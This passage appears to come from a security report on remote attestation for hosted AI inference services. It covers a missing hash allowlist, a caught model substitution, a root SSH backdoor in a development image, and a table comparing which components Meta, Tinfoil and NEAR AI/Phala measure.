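NEAR AI's gateway checks the evidence from each model server before forwarding a request. But its list of permitted Compose file hashes was empty, so it accepted any TDX machine with up-to-date firmware, whatever software that machine ran. A client can compensate by keeping its own list, as hermes-agent, a client that the registry recommends, does. For each model, it lists the permitted hashes of the operating system and Compose file, and the key server's public key.

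hermes-agent also compares the model named in the evidence with the one the user requested. On 5 May 2026, this check caught a silent substitution: the client had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the service was running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The check compares names, not weights, so it would miss a server that loaded different weights under the expected name.

The registry recorded a different problem with RedPill on the same day. The Phala models on RedPill ran on development versions of dstack's operating system, which include an SSH server. At boot, a script added the key in the environment variable DSTACK_AUTHORIZED_KEYS to the list of keys that could log in as root. The operator could supply that key and then log in to the machine that processed users' prompts.

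Attestation passed because the measured configuration included both the script and the variable's name. A client that compared the configuration's hash with a value from the provider would have found a match. Someone who read the configuration could see the login and refuse to connect, but couldn't remove it from the client's side. Phala's production image has no SSH server, so switching to it would solve the problem without changing the Compose file.

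### Coverage of the twelve parts

Meta's column in the table follows its October 2026 white paper. The other columns assume the verifier checks all the evidence each design provides. Venice gets models from NEAR AI and Phala, so their column also applies to Venice. Apple's and Google's servers use different hardware, and the twelve parts don't fit them well.

| Part | Meta | Tinfoil | NEAR AI and Phala |
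| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guest firmware | Launch measurement | Launch measurement | Launch measurement |
| Kernel | Launch measurement, indirectly | Launch measurement, indirectly | Runtime register |
| Initrd | Launch measurement, indirectly | Launch measurement, indirectly | Runtime register |
| Command line | Launch measurement, indirectly | Launch measurement, indirectly | Runtime register |
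| Root filesystem | Hash in the initrd | Launch measurement, indirectly | Runtime register, indirectly |
| Container | Log entry in the attestation bundle | Digest in the measured configuration | Compose file's hash, which fixes the image only if the file gives a digest |
| Serving engine | Same as the container | Same as the container | Same as the container |
| GPU firmware | Guest checks the GPU's report | No result in the registry | GPU's report, where the service provides one |
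| GPU driver | Same as the root filesystem | Same as the root filesystem | Same as the root filesystem |
| GPU kernels | Container, plus a logged cache of compiled kernels | Same as the container | Same as the container |
| Weights | Logged hash, but researchers can't examine them | Root hash in the measured configuration | No check of their hash in the registry |
| System prompt | Logged hash, but researchers can't examine it | Only if the measured configuration includes it | Only if the Compose file includes it |
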